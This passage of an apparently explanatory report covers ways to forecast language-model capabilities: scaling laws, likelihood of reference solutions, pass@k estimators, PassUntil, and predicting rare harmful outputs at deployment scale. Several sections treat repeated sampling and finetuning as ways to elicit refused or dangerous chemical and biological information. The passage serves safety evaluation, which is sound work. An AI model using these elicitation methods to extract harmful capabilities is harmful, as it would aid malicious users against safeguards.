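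The main run lasted about 1.4 million steps, and the researchers tested the model roughly every 14,000 steps, so the first four formats are only one or two tests apart. The last two came far later. An evaluator who used only true-or-false statements would have seen little sign during the main run that the model knew the facts, although it could complete sentences about them roughly 5% of the way through.

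Part of the delay surely came from the model learning to handle the format. To separate this from knowledge of the facts, Elhelo and colleagues checked whether a fact the model could already recall in one format was also available in other formats it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of cases, it wasn't available by the time it should have been. In a separate experiment on similar models, they found small sets of components whose removal damaged recall of a fact in one format but left it mostly intact in the others.

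Facts the model could produce in its own words usually carried over to other formats better than facts it could only recognise among options. This is a reason to use open questions and completions in safety tests, particularly since a malicious user would want the model to produce information. However, the facts were very simple, and skills such as finding a flaw in software may develop differently.

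### Limits of a reference solution

Most hard tasks have many valid solutions, and a reference solution is only one of them. A model that gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a 95% probability has a chance of about 5 × 10⁻²³ of writing that exact solution, yet it may easily solve the problem in other words or by another method. A model could get better at a task while the likelihood it assigns to the reference falls, if it shifts toward a different approach. Averaging over several experts' solutions, as Patel and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

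Memorisation can cause the opposite error. If the reference solution was in the training data, the model may give it a high probability without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families and suspect something like this in INCITE, whose results differed slightly from the rest.

A model can also assign a high likelihood to a solution it would never write unaided, because the evaluator supplies every earlier step and the model only has to continue from a correct position. Patel and colleagues treat this as a strength, since it gives a signal from models that can't yet solve anything. But following a solution is easier than finding one. Suppose a solution depends on one hard-to-guess token among 1,000, and a new model raises that token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The new model is a thousand times more likely to take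 the decisive step, but the average loss per token falls by only 0.007, which an evaluator could easily miss. Weighting the tokens helps only if that token happens to get a large weight.

The difficulty grows when a model has to act and respond to the results. In a recorded hacking attempt, each command depends on the computer's reply to the previous one. A model that preferred a different first command would have seen different replies, so the rest of the record would provide little evidence of what it would do. Patel and colleagues did not test their method on tasks of this kind.

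For the most dangerous capabilities, the reference solution is itself a hazard. Patel and colleagues suggest that human experts could write out solutions in fields where AI is still weak, such as drug discovery and protein design. To do the same for a biological weapon, someone would have to write correct instructions for making one, store them securely, and run them through every model under test. The evaluators couldn't publish the text, so few outsiders could check whether it was correct or the score meaningful. They could instead use short factual answers or harmless tasks that need similar skills, but would then have to show that likelihoods on those substitutes rise with the dangerous capability.

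## Forecasting success rates from loss and likelihood

Before training a model, developers estimate how often it will succeed by fitting a formula to the results of smaller models and extending it to the larger one. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law.

### The two-step method

Loss follows a smoother trend than accuracy, so many forecasters predict the loss first and then convert it. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, start with a formula for a model that has *N* parameters and trains on *D* tokens of text:

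task loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

Task loss here means the bits per byte of the correct answer. The first term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The researchers fit the five constants to the small models' task losses.

They then turn loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

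accuracy = *b* + *a* / (1 + exp(*s*(loss − *L*₀)))

When the loss is high, the model is guessing and its accuracy stays near *b*. As the loss falls, accuracy rises, fastest where the loss equals *L*₀, and then levels off near *a* + *b*. A larger *s* makes the rise steeper. To make a forecast, the developer puts the planned model size and amount of text into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

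Bhagia and colleagues tested this method on two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formulas to 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% of the computation used to train the two large ones. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the real accuracy. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. The worst forecasts were for ARC Challenge, at about 17% too low.

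Models with fewer than several billion parameters can't reliably pick the letter of the right option from a list, so the researchers made the task easier by checking which option's text had the lowest loss. The trend was smooth partly because they avoided a format in which the ability appears late.

They also found that forecasts tended to be worse on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated a lot across the last ten saved versions from its training. A developer can check for this fluctuation before paying to train the large model.

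### How a small error in loss grows

Suppose the second step gives this curve for some task:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(20(loss − 0.8)))

If the predicted loss is 0.80, the forecast success rate is 50%. If the actual loss is 0.85, the model will succeed only 27% of the time, and if it is 0.75, the model will succeed 73% of the time. The table shows how much the same 0.05 error changes the success rate at other points on the curve.

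| Predicted loss | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 0.05 higher | Accuracy if the loss is 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.25% | 0.09% | 0.67% |
| 0.95 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.65 | 95% | 88% | 98% |

In every row, the error multiplies or divides the odds of success by 2.7. In the top row that is less than half a percentage point, and a forecast that close would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark. The error matters more for a dangerous task, because an attacker who can keep trying would need about 1,100 attempts on average at a 0.09% success rate, but about 150 at 0.67%.

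The curve can also be wrong, especially if the small models nearly always fail. On the curve above, models with losses of 1.2 and 1.1 succeed 0.03% and 0.25% of the time. A gentler curve, with a steepness of 15 and a midpoint of 0.7, gives 0.06% and 0.25%. Evaluators would need tens of thousands of attempts from these two models to tell the curves apart, but at a loss of 0.8 the first curve gives a success rate of 50% and the gentler one gives 18%. Bhagia and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They added an artificial data point, with zero loss and perfect accuracy, partly because their small models were too weak on some tasks to determine the shape of the curve.

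### Forecasts from GPT-4 onwards

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains one of the best-known forecasts. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It skipped the loss and fitted a power law directly to the success rates:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*)

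Here *C* is training computation, and α and *k* are positive constants. OpenAI registered the forecast before training ended, using only information available before training began, so it couldn't adjust the formula to fit the result.

Taking the logarithm of success rates before averaging them gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45%, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a rate of 3%. If the success rate on the harder problem rises to 1%, the ordinary average barely changes, but the rate from the logarithms triples to 9%.

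The forecast was accurate, but it covered a favourable set of problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group and reported that the forecasts for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It also restricted the formula to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, because it couldn't measure lower success rates. Someone forecasting a dangerous capability would care most about problems like those OpenAI had to exclude.

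In 2024, Meta's developers forecast Llama 3's accuracy in two steps. They predicted the log-likelihood of the correct answer from training computation, then predicted accuracy from that log-likelihood. Bhagia and colleagues point out that Meta reported this forecast for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge. Also in 2024, Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks from its loss on ordinary web text. An average is easier to predict because the prediction errors on individual tasks partly cancel, but it is less useful to someone worried about one particular task.

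All of these forecasts need a series of models that a developer trained in much the same way. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) instead uses published scores for about 100 models from many families. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the paper summarises each model with a few underlying measures of capability. It uses simpler benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task. A regulator could use this approach without access to a company's training runs. But it predicts a model's score on one kind of test from its scores on others, so a forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet would have to predict those other scores too.

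### Predicting success within *k* attempts

Someone who wants a model to solve a problem usually can't give it a list of answers to choose from, but can often let it try again. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, compared three ways to predict it:

- from training computation *C*: −log(pass@k) = *E*₀ + *C*₀/*C*^α
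- from model size *N* and training tokens *D*: −log(pass@k) = *E*₀ + *N*₀/*N*^β + *D*₀/*D*^γ
- from the average probability *G* that the model gives to reference solutions: −log(pass@k) = *E*₀ + *K*₀ × (−log *G*)^κ

The left-hand side is 0 when the model always succeeds within *k* attempts and 4.6 when it does so 1% of the time. *E*₀ is the part that remains however much the model improves, so it caps the success rate. The computation formula resembles OpenAI's and one that Hu and colleagues derived from falling token losses.

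The researchers used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, along with versions saved partway through training. They sampled answers to 128 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 128 from MATH (competition mathematics), for values of *k* up to 10,000. They set aside the model that required the most compute, fitted the formulas to models that required less, and compared the predictions with its results.

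Increasing the number of attempts, *k*, changed the shape of the trend. On GSM8K, *E*₀ fell from about 2 to almost zero by 100 attempts, and the exponent α rose from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.38 at 10,000. Ten times as much computation divides the removable part of −log(pass@k) by 1.3 when α is 0.12 and by 2.4 when α is 0.38, so the improvement is easier to see with more attempts. On MATH, α reached 0.58 at 10,000 attempts, but *E*₀ was still about 0.45, which corresponds to a pass@k ceiling of 64%.

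These ceilings aren't reliable limits on what models can do. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the computation formula is the best case of the size-and-data formula, in which the developer always splits computation between model size and training text most efficiently. *E*₀ should therefore be the same in both. But in the GSM8K fits with few attempts, it was about 2 in one and 3.9 in the other, giving ceilings of 14% and 2%. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, although OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's training data.

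The same proof is a reason not to rely on computation alone. Developers often train small models on far more text than is most efficient, and these models will do worse than the formula based on computation predicts.

All three formulas predicted the success rate of the model that used the most computation about equally well. With 1 or 100 attempts, the computation formula was reliable on GSM8K once the fit included models with at least about 1/100 of that model's computation, and its error levelled off at around 10% of −log(pass@k). For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, an error of that size means a forecast between 1.4% and 3%. Relative errors were larger at 10,000 attempts, but they are harder to interpret when models solve nearly every problem. For example, if the true success rate is 99% and the forecast is 98%, −log(pass@k) is off by about 100%.

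On GSM8K, the constants in the formula based on reference solutions barely changed when the researchers fitted it only to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. The constants in the other two formulas settled only when the fit included larger models, with computation within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why the formula linking likelihood to success is stable. They find the link itself surprising, since the reference solution is only one of many valid ones. One plausible reason for the stability is that the formula relates two measurements of the same model, so it doesn't have to describe how efficiently training turned computation into ability. But that wouldn't explain the results on MATH, where its exponent was stable over only about a 100-fold range, compared with a 1,000-fold range for the exponent in the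 computation formula.

Stable constants did not make the forecasts more accurate. The formula also needs the large model's likelihood. A developer who hasn't trained that model would have to forecast the likelihood first, which is the first step of the two-step method and introduces the same errors.

### Tasks with no smooth trend

Forecasting accuracy from loss requires a predictable trend between the two. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted accuracy against loss for 46 tasks from earlier work by Gadre and colleagues. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, accuracy got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

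Patel and colleagues cite this finding by Lourie and colleagues as evidence that only a minority of these scaling laws extrapolate reliably. That goes a little further than the study, which classified the shapes of existing curves but did not test whether formulas fitted to small models predict the results of larger ones. Lourie and colleagues also counted sudden rises as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate. But the S-shaped curve in the two-step method can describe a sudden rise, as long as the results from small models show where it begins.

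Their other comparisons are more worrying for forecasters. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three showed quite different trends. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly in one group's results and changed direction in the other's. The groups used different model designs and question formats, including different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results seemed to have no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look smoother with a wider range of models.

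The text used to measure loss matters too. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, models trained on two different datasets followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured loss on computer code, one dataset looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a question-answering task, switching from web text to code reversed which dataset looked better. The shared perplexity thresholds that OpenAI has proposed would have the same problem, since the choice of text could change which of two companies' models scored better.

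### Predicting accuracy directly from computation

If each step adds errors, a forecaster might do better with one. Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy directly from model size and data, and missed by more than 30 points on average. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got the opposite result with a simple formula:

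−log(accuracy) = *A*/*C*^α

The researchers first rescaled accuracy on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. The formula applies to models trained with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which they set at 20 tokens per parameter. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted several formulas to the results of those trained with less compute, and predicted the results of those trained with more.

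| Method | Average relative error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 2.0% | 1.5 points |
| Direct, power law with a bend | 2.7% | 2.0 points |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve | 6.4% | 4.7 points |
| Two steps, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 points |

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the second step amplifies errors from the first. On ARC Challenge, the two-step S-curve fitted the small models better than the power law with a bend did, but predicted the large models less accurately.

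The size of the advantage is uncertain, since the paper elsewhere reports an average error of 4.7% for the simple power law across twelve benchmarks. The error was 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a coding benchmark. Both benchmarks require the model to produce its own answer, as most harmful uses would.

The two papers also differ in how far they extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues predicted results for models trained with at most 6.7 times the computation of those they fitted. Bhagia and colleagues predicted results for two models trained with roughly 80 and 200 times the computation of their largest small model. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded any run that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because such results were too noisy. Their method therefore can't be used until models succeed fairly often, which is late for a safety warning. A two-step forecaster can at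 least track the loss before then, although converting loss to accuracy still requires some successes.

Success rates are also hard to predict from computation when the training data changes. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on web text alone, the models performed at chance on mathematics and code. If a developer added code to the next model's training data, that model could gain an ability that nobody could have predicted from trends in computation.

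### Finetuning models that can only guess

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, consider the case in which every available model is still guessing. They finetune the models, training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models that get only a few examples in the prompt, and with more finetuning examples they do so at a still higher loss. The researchers can therefore observe the ability in a weak model and estimate the loss at which it would appear without finetuning.

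They describe accuracy with a line that is flat until the loss falls to *E*, the point of emergence, and then rises:

accuracy = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0)

They finetune on different numbers of examples, *D*, and fit a formula for how *E* moves:

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

To predict when an ordinary model will start to succeed, they set *D* to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

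The researchers fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved during training and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the correct loss, which was their margin for success. They then removed the more advanced versions of the small model to see how early a prediction could still work.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the prediction worked, in training computation |
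|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this is far short of the thousandfold range of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which relied on models that already solved the problems. The margin of 0.1 is also fairly generous, because a small drop in loss can require a much larger model. In a separate forecast for APPS, a hard coding benchmark, they predicted that Llama 2 models would start to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), more than four times as many. Nobody can check the APPS forecast without training a larger Llama 2 model on the same data.

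The method predicts when success begins but doesn't predict how often the model will succeed afterwards. The finetuned results are informative in themselves for a safety evaluator, because a malicious user might finetune a model too. But applying the method to a dangerous task would mean training models on examples of that task, which could create the capability the evaluator is worried about.

### Later training, agents and dangerous tasks

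Most of these forecasts cover school-type questions or short coding problems, and they apply to models that have only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers then train their models further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Krajewski and colleagues warn that this later training can change accuracy in ways their formulas don't cover. A formula based only on pretraining computation would not predict a jump in success that came from later training.

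In 2026, Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy using measures of how closely a model follows an expert's solution. For OLMo-3-7B, they used results from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Their typical error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from ordinary loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of computation. They also tracked the measures during a version's later training for reasoning, and predicted them at nearly twice the training covered by the fit. They did not forecast accuracy at this stage, though it mostly rose with the measures.

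Agents make both steps of a forecast harder. An agent's success depends on its harness and on how long it can work, and a formula based on model size and training data includes neither. If no model has yet completed a dangerous task, forecasters also have no successes to use in fitting the conversion from loss to success rate. Using a conversion fitted to a harmless task is risky, because the trend differed even between two versions of CommonsenseQA.

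## Repeated sampling and rare successes

Forecasters can't convert loss into a success rate for a task that no model has completed. But a model that fails 20 times in a row might succeed on its 2,000th attempt. By sampling that many attempts, evaluators can measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero.

### Pass@k and its estimator

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

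pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of about 63%. It would almost certainly fail a test that allows one attempt, but it would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Evaluators don't know *p*. They could make *n* attempts, count the *c* successes and put *c*/*n* into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this estimate is biased. On average it comes out too low. They use this instead:

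pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10 attempts and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 groups of five attempts, and 126 of them don't include the successful attempt, so the estimate is 50%. Putting 1/10 into the first formula gives 41%.

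Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on HumanEval's short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and for a small version of Codex the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature helps with many attempts because a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer gains little from them. An evaluator who measures the success rate over 100 attempts at the temperature that is best for one will therefore underestimate it.

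### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its tasks. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solved 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. The table gives pass@k for each problem and the average of the three, alongside pass@k for a set of problems that all have a 35.8% success rate, the mean of those three rates.

| Attempts | 90% problem | 17% problem | 0.5% problem | Average of the three | If all had 35.8% |
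|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 84% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 39% | 80% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.8% | 100% |

The average starts at the same point but climbs much more slowly, because after the first few attempts nearly all the remaining failures are on the hardest problem.

With more problems, the slow climb often follows a power law. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming and found that this formula often fits:

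−log(pass@k) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once most problems have at least one success, −log(pass@k) is close to the share still unsolved. The gains were large even for some weak models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, but every Pythia model scored zero there even with 10,000 attempts. The formula fit poorly in some cases, such as one Llama 3 model on formal proofs.

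The power law seems odd because failure on a single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall on individual mathematics problems and on harmful requests that models normally refuse. They also proved that the average across problems follows a power law with exponent *b* if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). In other words, the benchmark needs enough very hard problems, in the right proportions.

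In the simplest case, a benchmark's success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, and the average failure rate after *k* attempts is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If every problem had a success probability of 50%, the failure rate would be 0.1% after 10 attempts. The explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose failure rate fell faster than any power law when other researchers tried to get it to answer harmful requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had worked within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

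Brown and colleagues plotted pass@k against the number of attempts, on a logarithmic scale, for models of the same family. The curves for small and large models had similar shapes but were shifted along that axis. Larger models needed fewer attempts to reach the same success rate, by a roughly constant factor. If that holds, a small model's pass@1000 gives early warning of what a larger model in the family will do in a few attempts. Brown and colleagues overlaid the curves to compare them but did not test any such forecasts.

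### Estimating pass@k from fewer attempts

The estimator of Chen and colleagues works only if the evaluator makes at least *k* attempts per problem. To estimate pass@k for larger *k*, researchers usually plot the values they can measure, fit a straight line on logarithmic scales, which assumes a power law, and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this often fails. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and the power law may hold only for values of *k* larger than those measured. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

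Kazdan and colleagues instead model how difficulty varies across problems. They assume the problems' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, then average 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the resulting curve to estimate pass@k. For example, if α is 1 and β is 99, pass@k equals *k*/(*k* + 99), which is 1% for one attempt, 50% for 100 and 91% for 1,000.

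They also direct attempts to the problems where more sampling is most informative. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far or, if several are tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. Raising the success rate per attempt from 25% to 75% on an easy problem barely changes pass@1000, but raising it from 0.01% to 0.1% on a hard problem changes it a lot.

The method was tested on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Each forecasting method received only a small part of the data, and its predictions were compared with the full record. The proposed method's predictions were the closest across the models and datasets. Its choice of problems helped a lot in simulations where a few problems were much harder than the rest, but how much it contributed on real data was difficult to tell.

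This method extrapolates to more attempts by the same model, whereas the pretraining scaling laws of Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolate to a larger model. It also assumes every problem has a success probability above zero. After 50 failed attempts, a task the model can never do looks the same as one it does once in a million attempts, so the forecast for unsolved tasks depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't check success probabilities below about 0.01%, and they point out that AI companies need forecasts for far more attempts than the researchers could test.

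### PassUntil

A fixed number of attempts is wasteful for easy tasks and too small for hard ones. Hu and colleagues propose PassUntil, in which the evaluator keeps sampling until the model has succeeded *r* times and then stops. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success probability is:

*p* ≈ *r*/*K*

If the second success comes on attempt 4,000, the estimated success rate is 0.05%. Hu and colleagues set *r*, the required number of successes, to 1 or 2 to save computation, and stopped after 100,000 attempts (10,000 for HumanEval) if they hadn't reached it.

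The ratio *r*/*K* is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the success probability that makes the observed result most likely. With so few successes, it is noisy and too high on average. If the true probability is 0.1% and the evaluator stops at the first success, the estimates average about 0.7%, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. Waiting for more successes reduces the problem but takes more attempts.

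Hu and colleagues also derive a formula for how success should grow with model size. It starts from the assumption that a model's loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power of its size *N*:

loss on token *i* = *c*ᵢ × *N*^(−*a*)

The probability of the token is exp(−loss). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens adds up their losses, so with *c* as the sum of all the *c*ᵢ:

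success probability = exp(−*c* × *N*^(−*a*))

This requires every token to improve at the same rate *a*, a loss that can fall all the way to zero, and one dominant way of writing the correct answer. With *a* = 0.5, making the model four times bigger halves the exponent, which takes the square root of the success probability:

| Model size | Success probability | Average number of attempts for one success |
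|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 4 units | 1% | 100 |
| 16 units | 10% | 10 |
| 64 units | 32% | 3 |

A 20-attempt test would probably miss the rise from the first model to the second, but an evaluator who makes enough attempts can measure both models' success rates. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line, log(−log *p*) = log *c* − *a* × log *N*, so results from two or more small models are enough to draw the line and extend it.

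Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the largest. They made one forecast by fitting the average success rate and another by fitting the rate on each problem separately.

| Task (training data) | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate problems |
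|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date questions (code and text) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis (code and text) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first HumanEval forecast, which was off by 0.05% of the actual rate. The other three forecasts from separate problems were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The simpler method did better on the film task.

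Fitting each problem separately usually helps because problems improve at different speeds. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hard problem, it was zero for the three smallest models and then rose from 0.06% to 0.8%. The easy problem dominates the average until its success rate nears 100%, and then a forecast based on the average goes wrong. For problems with too few successes to fit, the researchers also used the loss on the correct answer, so the most accurate forecast did not come from sampling alone.

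The forecast also covers a short range. The target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and took about 2.5 times as much computation to train. Success rates of a few tenths of a percent are still well below what most tests could detect, and forecasting them to within 20% is impressive. But a developer planning a model with ten times the computation would be using the formula well outside the range tested, and on some other tasks success grew faster than the formula allows.

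### Rare behaviours at deployment scale

A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use results from the small test to predict the worst results among the billions. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows a given behaviour, such as providing dangerous information. Two prompts that both fail in testing may have elicitation probabilities of 0.1% and 0.00001%, which shows that the first came much closer to producing the behaviour.

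Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues find that the highest values tend to follow this pattern:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*c*)

They fit the constants *A* and *c* to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend the curve. If one test prompt in 100 reaches 0.01% and one in 1,000 reaches 0.1%, the formula predicts that one in 10,000 will reach 0.6% and one in 100,000 will reach 2%. The formula has the same form as PassUntil's law, with the number of prompts in place of model size.

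Most of the researchers' tests involved prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was about 50-fold, but under 2 percentage points because many of the probabilities were so small. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and these occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

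Those tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telling keyword. Forecasts of whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

A company also has to worry about prompts that rarely produce a harmful response. If users send 100,000 prompts that each have a 0.001% chance of producing one, there is a 63% chance that at least one prompt does.

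The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Real attackers change their prompts when they see what fails, so they may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Some of the tested models were also trained to refuse harmful requests, so a rare harmful response may reflect a failure to refuse rather than an ability that rarely appears. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would show more clearly whether the model has the capability.

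### Lucky guesses and faulty checkers

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of answering correctly at least once in ten attempts. Repeated sampling is therefore useless for multiple-choice tests, so Hu and colleagues limit PassUntil to tasks where random guessing would score about zero.

Guessing can also affect questions that look open-ended. In the film task, some titles were common words that a model could produce by accident. Small and large models did about equally well on those questions, which suggested that success depended little on ability, so Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 questions. An evaluator can check any task for this by testing whether success rises with model size.

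Brown and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that a Llama 3 model gave to school mathematics problems. The reasoning was sound in 96 cases. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, it was sound in 11 of 15 cases, and 3 of the other 4 involved a problem with a wrong answer key. This suggests that few of the model's correct answers were lucky guesses, but the hardest group contained only five problems. They also report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000 attempts. Many answers in that benchmark are small whole numbers, so some of those successes were probably guesses.

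The chance that the program checking the answers wrongly accepts one also grows with the number of attempts. If it accepts one bad answer in 1,000, a model that can't do the task has a 63% chance of "passing" at least once in 1,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. When a dangerous capability shows up once in thousands of attempts, someone should read the transcript before anyone relies on the result.

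### Whether a base model already has the ability

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model, which has only been pretrained. On one view, it mostly makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, a base model's pass@1000 would be an early measure of how well the finished model will do on its first attempt. A test with few attempts would miss the base model's occasional successes, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly after training.

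One objection to pass@k is that it no longer measures ability when the number of attempts is large enough. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually solve every problem. By that standard, a model producing random characters can write any computer program. A success within 100 attempts is good evidence that the base model has most of what it needs to solve the problem, but a success within a billion might be close to chance.

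A safety evaluator can use the number without settling this dispute. Reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, and Kazdan and colleagues mention choosing how many attempts to make at hard problems so that at least some succeed. If a base model completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, a developer or a malicious user with the right equipment has a success to reinforce. Finding no successes is less informative, because training on easier tasks might give the model skills that sampling the base model would never reveal.

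### Recognising a success and affording the failures

Pass@k counts a success even if nobody could pick it out from the failures. Chen and colleagues measured the difference this makes using a further-trained version of Codex. With 100 attempts per problem and a perfect checker, the model solved 77.5% of HumanEval problems. When they instead chose the answer with the highest average log-likelihood, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%.

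More attempts can widen the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it. On competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues found that increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised a Llama 3 model's pass@k, the share of problems it solved at least once, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they selected one answer per problem, either by taking the most common or by using another model to score the answers, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer misses a correct one that appears only twice in 10,000 attempts.

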